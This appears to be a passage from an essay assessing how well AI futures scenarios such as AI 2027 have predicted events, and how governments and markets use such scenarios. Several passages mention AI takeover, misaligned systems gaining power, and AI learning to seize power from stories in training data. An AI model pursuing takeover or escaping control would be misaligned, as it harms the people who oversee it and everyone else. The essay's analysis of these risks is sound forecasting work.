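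The grade for one measure depends on which prediction is used. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the team's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the team mistakenly showed the public. The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are grouped. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, where progress was mostly on pace. A simple average of all 15 gives 75 percent of the predicted pace, and the median is 84 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, so that computing power wouldn't dominate, and got between 58 and 66 percent. They chose the less flattering method and explained why, which counts in their favour.

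To turn the pace into dates, they stretched the calendar. In the story, takeoff begins about 21 months after publication and reaches superintelligence after about 32. At 65 percent of the speed, these become

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 32 / 0.65 ≈ 49 months,

so takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

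The unquantified predictions for 2025 varied in difficulty. As predicted, agents that could order food or book trips appeared but struggled to find users, while coding agents spread quickly. But the AI Futures Project admits that its description of how companies train models was already true when it published the scenario. It also underestimated how close the race would be. In the scenario, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, whereas in reality the leading American companies were at most about two months apart. Another prediction was that chatbots would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 without a user's encouragement. A possible counterexample is the "MechaHitler" episode, in which xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, though users had provoked some of it.

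People outside the team reached similar conclusions. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found events about one month behind the story by the end of September 2025, but noted that the predictions it checked were the easiest to verify. Johannes Haus, a consultant, split the scenario into 66 testable hypotheses and until recently put progress at about 70 percent of the projected pace. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports his estimate in a summary of a December check by *MIT Technology Review*. The magazine found the story largely right about revenue, electricity use, spending on data centres, coding and hacking, but wrong about a 30 percent rise in the stock market and a protest of 10,000 people against AI in Washington. James Pethokoukis, the economic commentator who doubts Plan A's growth figures, said the predictions about models had been good but those about their social and economic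 effects had been wrong.

*What 2026 looks like* has the same weakness. A model's capabilities depend on inputs such as chips, data and research, which have fairly steady trends, whereas protests and share prices depend on how millions of people react.

### How the authors' dates moved

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to later dates during 2025. It moved them earlier again in 2026, and by November they were close to the dates in the story.

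| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for AGI is 2028, and the team's medians range from 2028 to 2035 |
| February 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding is 2029, and Lifland's is in the early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves to mid-2028, and Lifland's moves by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Dates become slightly earlier; Kokotajlo gives a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
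| November 2026 | The whole team expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

The last change is larger than the difference in dates, because the later forecast is for a harder milestone. In April, Kokotajlo expected an automated coder in mid-2028. Seven months later, he expected a superhuman researcher before mid-2028.

The August revision mostly improved the method. The team had relied on the length of coding tasks, although nobody knew what length corresponded to an automated coder. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* added two other measures, companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers.

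The change in November came mainly from one report. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.7). By that measure, events were five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

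In the February grading, AI's contribution to AI research was one of the measures furthest behind, at only 17 percent of the story's prediction, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. Nine months later, that contribution appeared to be ahead of schedule. A reader who had extended the story's timeline to match the February pace would have been misled, because the pace changed.

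In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Lifland and colleagues therefore also tried several simpler methods. Extending Anthropic's figures on the automation of its research pointed to late 2027, and extending its staff's reports of how much AI helped them pointed to mid-2028. The team says it has not established why its model was wrong.

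Much depends on whether METR's estimate is right. Newsroom America says the analysis relied heavily on evidence from Anthropic, much of it redacted or based on staff estimates. Staff estimates can be inaccurate. In an earlier METR trial, experienced developers thought AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. The trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones, but it is a good reason to measure productivity as well as ask staff about it. METR has found this difficult because it could not recruit enough developers willing to work without AI for a later study.

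Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the forecasts should have moved earlier, but by less. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He also thinks many people should have revised their views months before, since the companies had already been describing how fast their work was going.

### Did other forecasters do better?

Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that anyone who held the story's mistakes against him should produce an equally detailed story from the same year that had done better. That is a reasonable demand when judging his skill, but few such stories exist. The outside reader compared him with Isaac Asimov, whose predictions averaged 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 2. Kokotajlo averaged 1.43 by the reader's calculation, or 1.34 by the counts given above, but Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average.

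Ordinary forecasts offer a closer comparison. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September.

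Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and they were only slightly so. Todd found that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. *AI 2027* was about as accurate. Actual progress ran at 65 to 75 percent of the pace it predicted, so six months of progress in the scenario took eight or nine months in reality.

The errors went in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey that asked people to forecast many of the same measures for 2025. Respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to be 88 percent by the end of the year, while the actual figure was 81 percent. But they underestimated the AI companies' total revenue by about half. Whether the forecasters seem too excited about AI or not excited enough therefore depends on which measure is used.

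### The British ranges

The Government Office for Science reviewed its 2023 scenarios for the June 2026 update and decided that the five critical uncertainties still covered the main questions about AI. It changed the uncertainties only slightly but entirely rewrote the evidence behind them.

By early 2026 AI had not passed the 2023 set's upper extreme for capability, a self-improving AGI, but progress no longer looked as gradual as the lower extreme required. The office cites METR figures in which the length of software tasks that AI could complete about half the time rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling about every three months. The office cautions that the measure covers one kind of task and that succeeding half the time does not make a system reliable.

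International relations had changed as well. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had cost far less to train than its Western competitors, and China went on to lead in open-weight models. American policy moved from safety towards growth. The office could fit these changes into its existing uncertainties about access and cooperation, which suggests that it had chosen them well. But the test was lenient, because the office says that the real future will mix elements of all its scenarios and may move from one to another, so hardly any single event could show that the set was wrong.

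Checking a particular limit is a more demanding test. In the two least advanced futures of the 2026 set, AI in 2030 outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks and is still limited at producing novel insights. Four months after the office published this, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post from December 2026, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

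In mathematics, AI passed the set's lowest level more than three years before the date it describes. That level might still be accurate for other fields. A computer can check a proof, so an AI can try many ideas and keep the ones that work, but no program can quickly check a new theory of inflation. Mathematics is also only one of many cognitive tasks, so AI could solve famous problems and still be worse than people at most office work. The office should probably keep the slow future but describe its AI as brilliant in some fields and mediocre in others.

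The two futures are also the only ones in the set where adoption is moderate or low. Deleting them would leave a department with no future in which companies are slow to use AI, though that remains quite possible.

Events had similarly overtaken the OECD's lowest trajectory by the time it was published. The lowest scenarios in both sets assumed too little progress, which fits Todd's finding. A scenario that assumes progress will stop soon can become obsolete during a year of drafting and review.

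### The stages nobody has scored

All these grades concern the early parts of the stories. *What 2026 looks like* ends in 2026 because Kokotajlo found the next part difficult to write. He later explained that AI takes over in his unfinished draft for 2027, and that he expected this to follow from the trends in the published chapters. He suspects that many readers who thought AGI was decades away found the story about right without seeing where he thought it led.

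Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) grades eight of its main predictions and finds three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fall behind. The essay's two most important claims, an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 and a decisive advantage from superintelligence in the 2030s, are the ones it is too early to judge. The scorecard also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to adjust the standard later.

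Accurate early chapters are weaker evidence for the later ones than they seem. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, agree with the AI Futures Project that it will behave like one until something like AGI exists. Better coding agents in 2025 therefore fit both views. The stock market and the absence of the predicted protest slightly support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they expect society to change slowly. METR's estimate supports the AI Futures Project's view more strongly, because it concerns the process that is supposed to cause takeoff. But even if AI is speeding up research, that doesn't show that the resulting systems will be misaligned or that people will hand them power.

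Kokotajlo told Collier that his record should change her mind somewhat, but that *AI 2027* covers more technological transitions than his first story, from 2021. That story went from models that predict text to chatbots, then to models that reason before answering, and finally to agents. *AI 2027* adds large organisations of agents, systems that keep learning as they work, new designs and an intelligence explosion. Predicting the next product correctly does not guarantee being right about what a superintelligence would do.

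There are also very few cases, and the two most carefully graded stories are not independent tests of the method because Kokotajlo led the writing of both. People graded the 2021 story partly because it had become famous for doing well, while other scenarios from the same period attracted less attention. A fair test would collect many scenarios when they are published and have people who had no part in writing them grade them all on the same date.

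The next stage may be harder to check because most of the decisive events in *AI 2027* happen inside a company, out of public view. *MIT Technology Review* warns that AI companies may stop releasing their best models if they come to value them more as research tools than as products. Outsiders would then have to judge the pace of progress from leaks and from what the companies choose to disclose.

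## How do scenarios affect decisions?

Planners can work out how a policy would fare in each scenario without knowing which one will come true. Suppose a British department is considering a large retraining programme and tests it against the Government Office for Science's futures for 2030. In Slow Burn, job losses mostly affect junior staff, so many of the places would go unused. In Augmented Growth, retraining would help people move into the many new jobs. In Transformation Economy, only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, and retraining would not create more vacancies. In Take-Off, AI may be able to do the new jobs before people finish training for them. The programme works well only where employers are still hiring, so the department might add income support for the futures where they aren't.

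This kind of stress test uses scenarios that someone else wrote, whereas in scenario scrutiny a plan's supporters write the scenario in which the plan works.

In a RAND report written mainly for American policymakers, Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. Some are worth having whether it comes in 2030, in 2050 or through a technology quite different from today's. These include building AI expertise among officials, developing the ability to test new models, tracking trends, and creating forums where governments can coordinate. Other policies make sense only on a particular timeline, such as strict near-term safety rules if AGI is close, or waiting to see what happens to jobs if it isn't. Sarma and colleagues want governments to start on the first group now and to be explicit about the assumptions behind the second.

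Even the first group doesn't help in every future. A testing institute that opens in 2031 comes too late if a dangerous model appears in 2028. Sarma and colleagues admit that on the shortest credible timelines many of their recommended preparations wouldn't be ready, and they prioritize measures that governments can carry out quickly.

### When to change course

A policy that rests on an assumption needs a trigger, an observable event that prompts planners to reconsider. In two examples from Sarma and colleagues, planners should revise any scenario that assumes a long wait for AGI if AI systems can complete weeks-long software projects on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

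Different policies should respond to different evidence. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a risk as soon as it exists, even if nobody sells it, so security measures should respond to what models can do in tests. Help for workers can wait until jobs, wages and productivity visibly change. But legislators need years to set up better unemployment insurance and retraining, so they have to create these programs before the job losses come. Sarma and colleagues argue that support for research shouldn't depend on a trigger, because stopping and restarting it is costly.

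They also list five things to monitor, with the position in early 2026:

| What to watch | Early 2026 | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on unfamiliar problems | Expert level on some tests, well below it on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath | Are current methods enough for AGI? |
| AI's share of AI research | Much help with programming, but people direct the research | How fast will takeoff be? |
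| Productivity and adoption | Gains for some workers, none visible in national statistics | How fast will the economy change? |
| Cost of training a leading model | $100 million to $1 billion | Does more computing power still bring better models? |
| Cyber, biological and autonomous operations | Broad knowledge, limited ability to act alone | Are dangerous abilities becoming usable? |

The first row soon became outdated. Elsewhere in the same report, Sarma and colleagues write that a Google model scored roughly 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Benjamin Todd reports that AI had reached 94 percent on FrontierMath by September. An official who reviewed these indicators once a year would have missed most of the change, which is why Sarma and colleagues want something closer to the constant monitoring of financial markets.

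A trigger also has to leave enough time to act. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, keeps doubling about every three months, it will grow from one working day to two working weeks in about ten months. A government that waited until AI could complete two-week tasks before starting a three-year legislative process would probably be too late.

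Sarma and colleagues want explicit triggers for reassessment, but warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional examinations and beaten tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They conclude that nobody can specify the right threshold or the right response far in advance. The same history could support the opposite conclusion, since governments can easily ignore a milestone if they haven't committed to a response. A reasonable compromise would be to commit to a procedure. For example, a government could decide now that if AI passes a given threshold, named officials will meet within a month and publish either a new plan or their reasons for keeping the old one.

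### Three rules, three answers

Sarma and colleagues recommend strategies that do reasonably well across several plausible futures, but "reasonably well" can mean different things. The table below uses invented losses, in billions of pounds, for a government that can wait, pay for all its safeguards early, or pay for some now and add the rest when a trigger is met.

| Strategy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Rapid progress | Worst loss | Worst regret |
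|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 30 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Act early | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Act in stages | 8 | 15 | 55 | 55 | 15 |

A strategy's regret in a given future is its loss minus the smallest loss that any of the strategies would have had in that future. If progress is rapid, waiting leads to a loss of 100 and acting early leads to a loss of 40, so the regret from waiting is 60.

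A planner who wants the smallest worst loss acts early. One who wants the smallest worst regret acts in stages. A third planner thinks that slow progress has a 90 percent chance, continued progress 9 percent and rapid progress 1 percent. For this planner, the expected loss from waiting is

0.9 × 0 + 0.09 × 30 + 0.01 × 100 = 3.7,

compared with 9.1 for acting in stages and 20.2 for acting early, so the best choice is to wait. All three planners accept the same futures and the same losses.

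The British and CFG sets don't include likelihoods, so a department can apply the first two rules to them but not the third. The result still isn't neutral, because the worst loss depends on which extreme futures are in the set. If the office had left out rapid progress, acting in stages would have the smallest worst loss, so whoever selects the scenarios may also determine the policy.

Regret depends on which strategies are being compared. If a minister rules out waiting, the smallest available loss in the slow future rises from 0 to 8, and the worst regret from acting early falls from 20 to 12. Acting in stages still has a worst regret of 15, so the rule of minimising the worst regret now selects acting early, though the losses from both strategies are the same as before.

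A reader who assumes, without evidence, that the three futures are equally likely would choose to act in stages, by a narrow margin of 26 to 26.7.

Rough probabilities could be enough to rule out some choices. With these losses, waiting can have the smallest expected loss only if the chance of slow progress is above 65 percent, and acting early only if the chance of rapid progress is above 25 percent.

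The argument for acting in stages also depends on the trigger coming in time. If a late warning raised the loss from acting in stages under rapid progress from 55 to more than 60, acting early would also have the smaller worst regret.

Sarma and colleagues' advice on security is closest to the first rule. They recommend assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, because a government caught unprepared loses more than one that builds its testing laboratories too soon. They also warn that this reasoning, taken far enough, can justify almost any amount of spending. Early regulation can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back open-source developers and discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost. Those losses belong in the row for acting early, but officials can easily leave them out because they are hard to count.

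### Use and influence

Governments and companies use AI scenarios. The British office wrote its scenarios for government departments, Canada's Privy Council Office helped run the Ottawa workshop, and RAND has run exercises in which officials respond to invented crises. Leading AI companies have reportedly rehearsed for a public backlash. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), from a volunteer-style research programme run by Arcadia Impact, uses a library of scenarios to assess how well prepared people are for an AI crisis. Within weeks of publishing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues had almost a million visitors to their website, and members of the team had given a talk at OpenAI.

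None of this proves that anyone decided differently because of a scenario, since even a widely read story may not change its readers' plans. One clear case of influence involves the AI Futures Project itself, which wrote Plan A out as a story and then revised the plan to include a programme to develop verification technology.

Exercises can also produce ideas the organisers hadn't thought of. In Jasmine Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo describes a game in which players asked a very capable AI to build a reliable lie detector. The American and Chinese leaders could then test each other's officials every day, which made a treaty easier to trust. The president also used the lie detector to test his own staff for loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo's team had not considered either possibility before the game.

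New ideas are useful, but they aren't evidence that people make better decisions afterwards. The accounts of the RAND, Canadian and European exercises record what participants recommended, but don't compare their later decisions with those of similar officials who never took part. The forecasting tournament that trained some people in scenario development came closer to a fair test, but it measured the accuracy of their forecasts rather than the quality of their decisions.

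More accurate forecasts may not help much either. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, an essay by someone whose job is to think about the future for decision-makers, argues that forecasts can become faster, cheaper and more accurate without becoming useful to the people who decide. Sarma and colleagues attribute the problem to the questions forecasters are asked. As well as asking when AGI will arrive, they would also ask how the date changes if a government invests more or reaches an agreement with a rival, which would give a minister an answer to act on.

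### The story that moved the market

In February 2026 a scenario had an effect that was measurable within a day. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, and Alap Shah published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written as a memo from June 2028. As Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, companies in the story replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI, which replaces more workers. People who have lost good salaries stop spending and default on their mortgages. Software companies default too, because their customers use AI to write their own programs. Unemployment reaches 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 falls by 38 percent.

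The scenario appeared on a Sunday. On Monday, shares in DoorDash, American Express, KKR and Blackstone fell by at least 6 percent, according to Vlastelica and Ford's *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade*. Uber, Visa and Mastercard, which the scenario also named, fell by at least 4 percent. TheStreet Pro's *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* called the scenario the primary reason for the selling. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) was more cautious, suggesting that fiction somebody had published independently may have helped, for the first time, to push the market down that week.

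The scenario may not have been the only cause of the falls in share prices. IBM fell the most, by 13 percent, but on the same day Anthropic announced that its coding tool could help modernise COBOL, an old programming language that mainly runs on IBM's computers. The writer Nassim Taleb also warned of bankruptcies among software companies, and investors had been nervous about AI for weeks. The falls in delivery and payment companies are stronger evidence of the scenario's influence, because it described AI agents taking their business and Anthropic's announcement had little to do with them.

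Citrini had stated plainly that it was publishing a scenario and not a prediction, but investors sold anyway. Even a scenario they think unlikely can justify a lower share price. If their estimate of the chance that a company will lose 60 percent of its value rises by ten percentage points, its shares should fall by about 6 percent. The price alone doesn't show whether such a fall is panic or a sensible response to a risk that investors had overlooked.

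Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied within days. Its analyst Frank Flight pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers had risen by 11 percent in a year. He argued that replacing office workers on such a scale would need far more computing power, which would push up its price until people were cheaper for some tasks. He also argued that the scenario requires wages to collapse and the owners of AI to spend almost none of their profits. Flight could object to specific steps because Citrini had spelled out its chain of causes. The objection about wages and profits is less decisive than it sounds, because workers can do badly while the economy grows. Lichtenberg mentions the "Engels' pause", a period in early industrial Britain when output per person rose and wages stagnated.

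### Stories that come true because people believe them

Sarma and colleagues give Moore's Law as an example of a forecast that helped bring about what it predicted. Gordon Moore observed a regular improvement in computer chips, and the industry then used the trend to plan its research and investment. Companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't match it. This coordination was useful for chips, but a belief that rivals are racing towards superintelligence could speed up the race in the same way.

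Kokotajlo told Sun that this worry keeps him up at night "a bit". He expects AI companies to use *AI 2027* to raise money, and to quote its account of China to justify cutting corners on safety. He defends the scenario by arguing that the companies would find another excuse without it, and that the public needs to know where AI is heading to change direction.

These defences are compatible if the companies already know most of what is in the story and the public doesn't. Otherwise, a scenario too weak to affect companies might also be too weak to affect voters. Kokotajlo believes the companies do know more than the public, and says many people there expect something like *AI 2027*. But investors and generals may know less than the engineers, and they can also speed up a race.

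A scenario can also change how officials interpret events. In *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a conversation with the AI researcher Saffron Huang, Jessica Dai says that countries in the Cold War could treat almost anything an adversary did as proof that it wanted to escalate. An official who has read several stories in which China steals an American model may mistake an ambiguous network fault for theft, and the response could provoke a real attack.

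A scenario can also help prevent the outcome it predicts. If it frightens a government into regulating AI and the disaster never comes, a later grader will mark the scenario wrong even though it did what its writers hoped. Dai mentions a suspicion that confident forecasts of a Hillary Clinton victory in 2016 led some of her supporters to stay home, but concedes that nobody can really check this. Scenario writers could excuse any failed prediction by saying that their warning worked, so they should have to show who changed course and when.

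Sun also asked whether AI systems might learn to seize power from stories like *AI 2027* in their training data. Kokotajlo replied that companies should remove such stories, but that nobody should trust a system whose loyalty depends on their removal. He compared this to finding raccoons in a rocket's machinery, where engineers should take the raccoons out but astronauts still shouldn't board.

### Prediction or advocacy?

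Huang mainly objects that *AI 2027* makes the future look like something that happens to people. The story moves so smoothly from one event to the next that readers can't see where anyone could have intervened, and the forecasters' credentials make it seem inevitable. A friend of hers who works on AI safety found it discouraging. The decisive moment is a 6 to 4 committee vote, which leaves humanity's fate to a couple of people and gives everyone else nothing to do. Huang and Dai would have liked the scenario to mark the points of leverage and include the action that could have changed the outcome at each one.

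Huang also objects to anchoring, in which people stay close to the first figure or story they meet. The writers show readers one line on a graph and then explain that the uncertainty is enormous. She argues that by then readers already have that line in mind. The confusion over the year in the title suggests she is right.

Kokotajlo replied to Huang that the team did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and didn't expect to have enough influence to do so. He said recommendations would follow, and would make more sense once people understood the default path. Huang thought Kokotajlo underrated his influence and should have published the scenario and the recommendations together. The recommendations came in *AI 2040*, fifteen months after the first scenario. Until then, readers had a detailed account of the danger and much less about how to avoid it.

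Kokotajlo largely agrees with his critics about anchoring. He calls the probability of the exact story "extremely small" and wants many people to write alternatives, so that readers see many possible paths instead of one. But the team's scenario contest attracted only about 15 entries, most of them poor.

In Sun's summary, the statistician and computer scientist Ben Recht objects more generally that forecasts and expert surveys mix evidence with advocacy, because the people who frame them always do so to advance their own goals. Huang noticed something similar in *AI 2027*, where the forces that drive the story are the ones AI safety researchers already worried about.

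Kokotajlo's team had denied this from the start. In a footnote that a commenter quotes in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, they wrote that some people mix prediction with recommendation to make a prophecy come true, and added, "We emphatically are not doing this". Kokotajlo told Sun that most fiction is written to entertain or to prove a point, while he was trying to guess what would happen. Sun believes him, partly because putting dates on predictions exposes the writers to ridicule if they are wrong.

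Kokotajlo and colleagues also bet the researcher Jan Kulveit $100 against his $800 that *AI 2027* would prove at least as accurate as *What 2026 looks like*. At those odds, they need only a one-in-nine chance of winning to break even, so the bet doesn't show great confidence. Dated claims, bets and published grades make it harder to distort a forecast to suit a cause. They work best for claims about revenue or test scores, but help little with the claim that a misaligned AI would take over, which matters most to the team's policy proposals.

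Recht's objection is also about framing. Even a sincere writer has to decide which company to follow, which dangers to describe in detail and where the story ends. Since *AI 2027* came out, its lead author has proposed limits on AI companies to a Senate subcommittee. That doesn't make the forecast wrong, but a senator who hears both the forecast and the proposal should ask for a scenario from someone who opposes the limits.

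Labels can help if writers apply them to the parts of a story as well as the whole. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms of MIRI considers the race ending the only realistic one and calls the slowdown ending an exercise in hope. He doesn't object to such exercises and has written one himself, but he thinks writers should label them as such.
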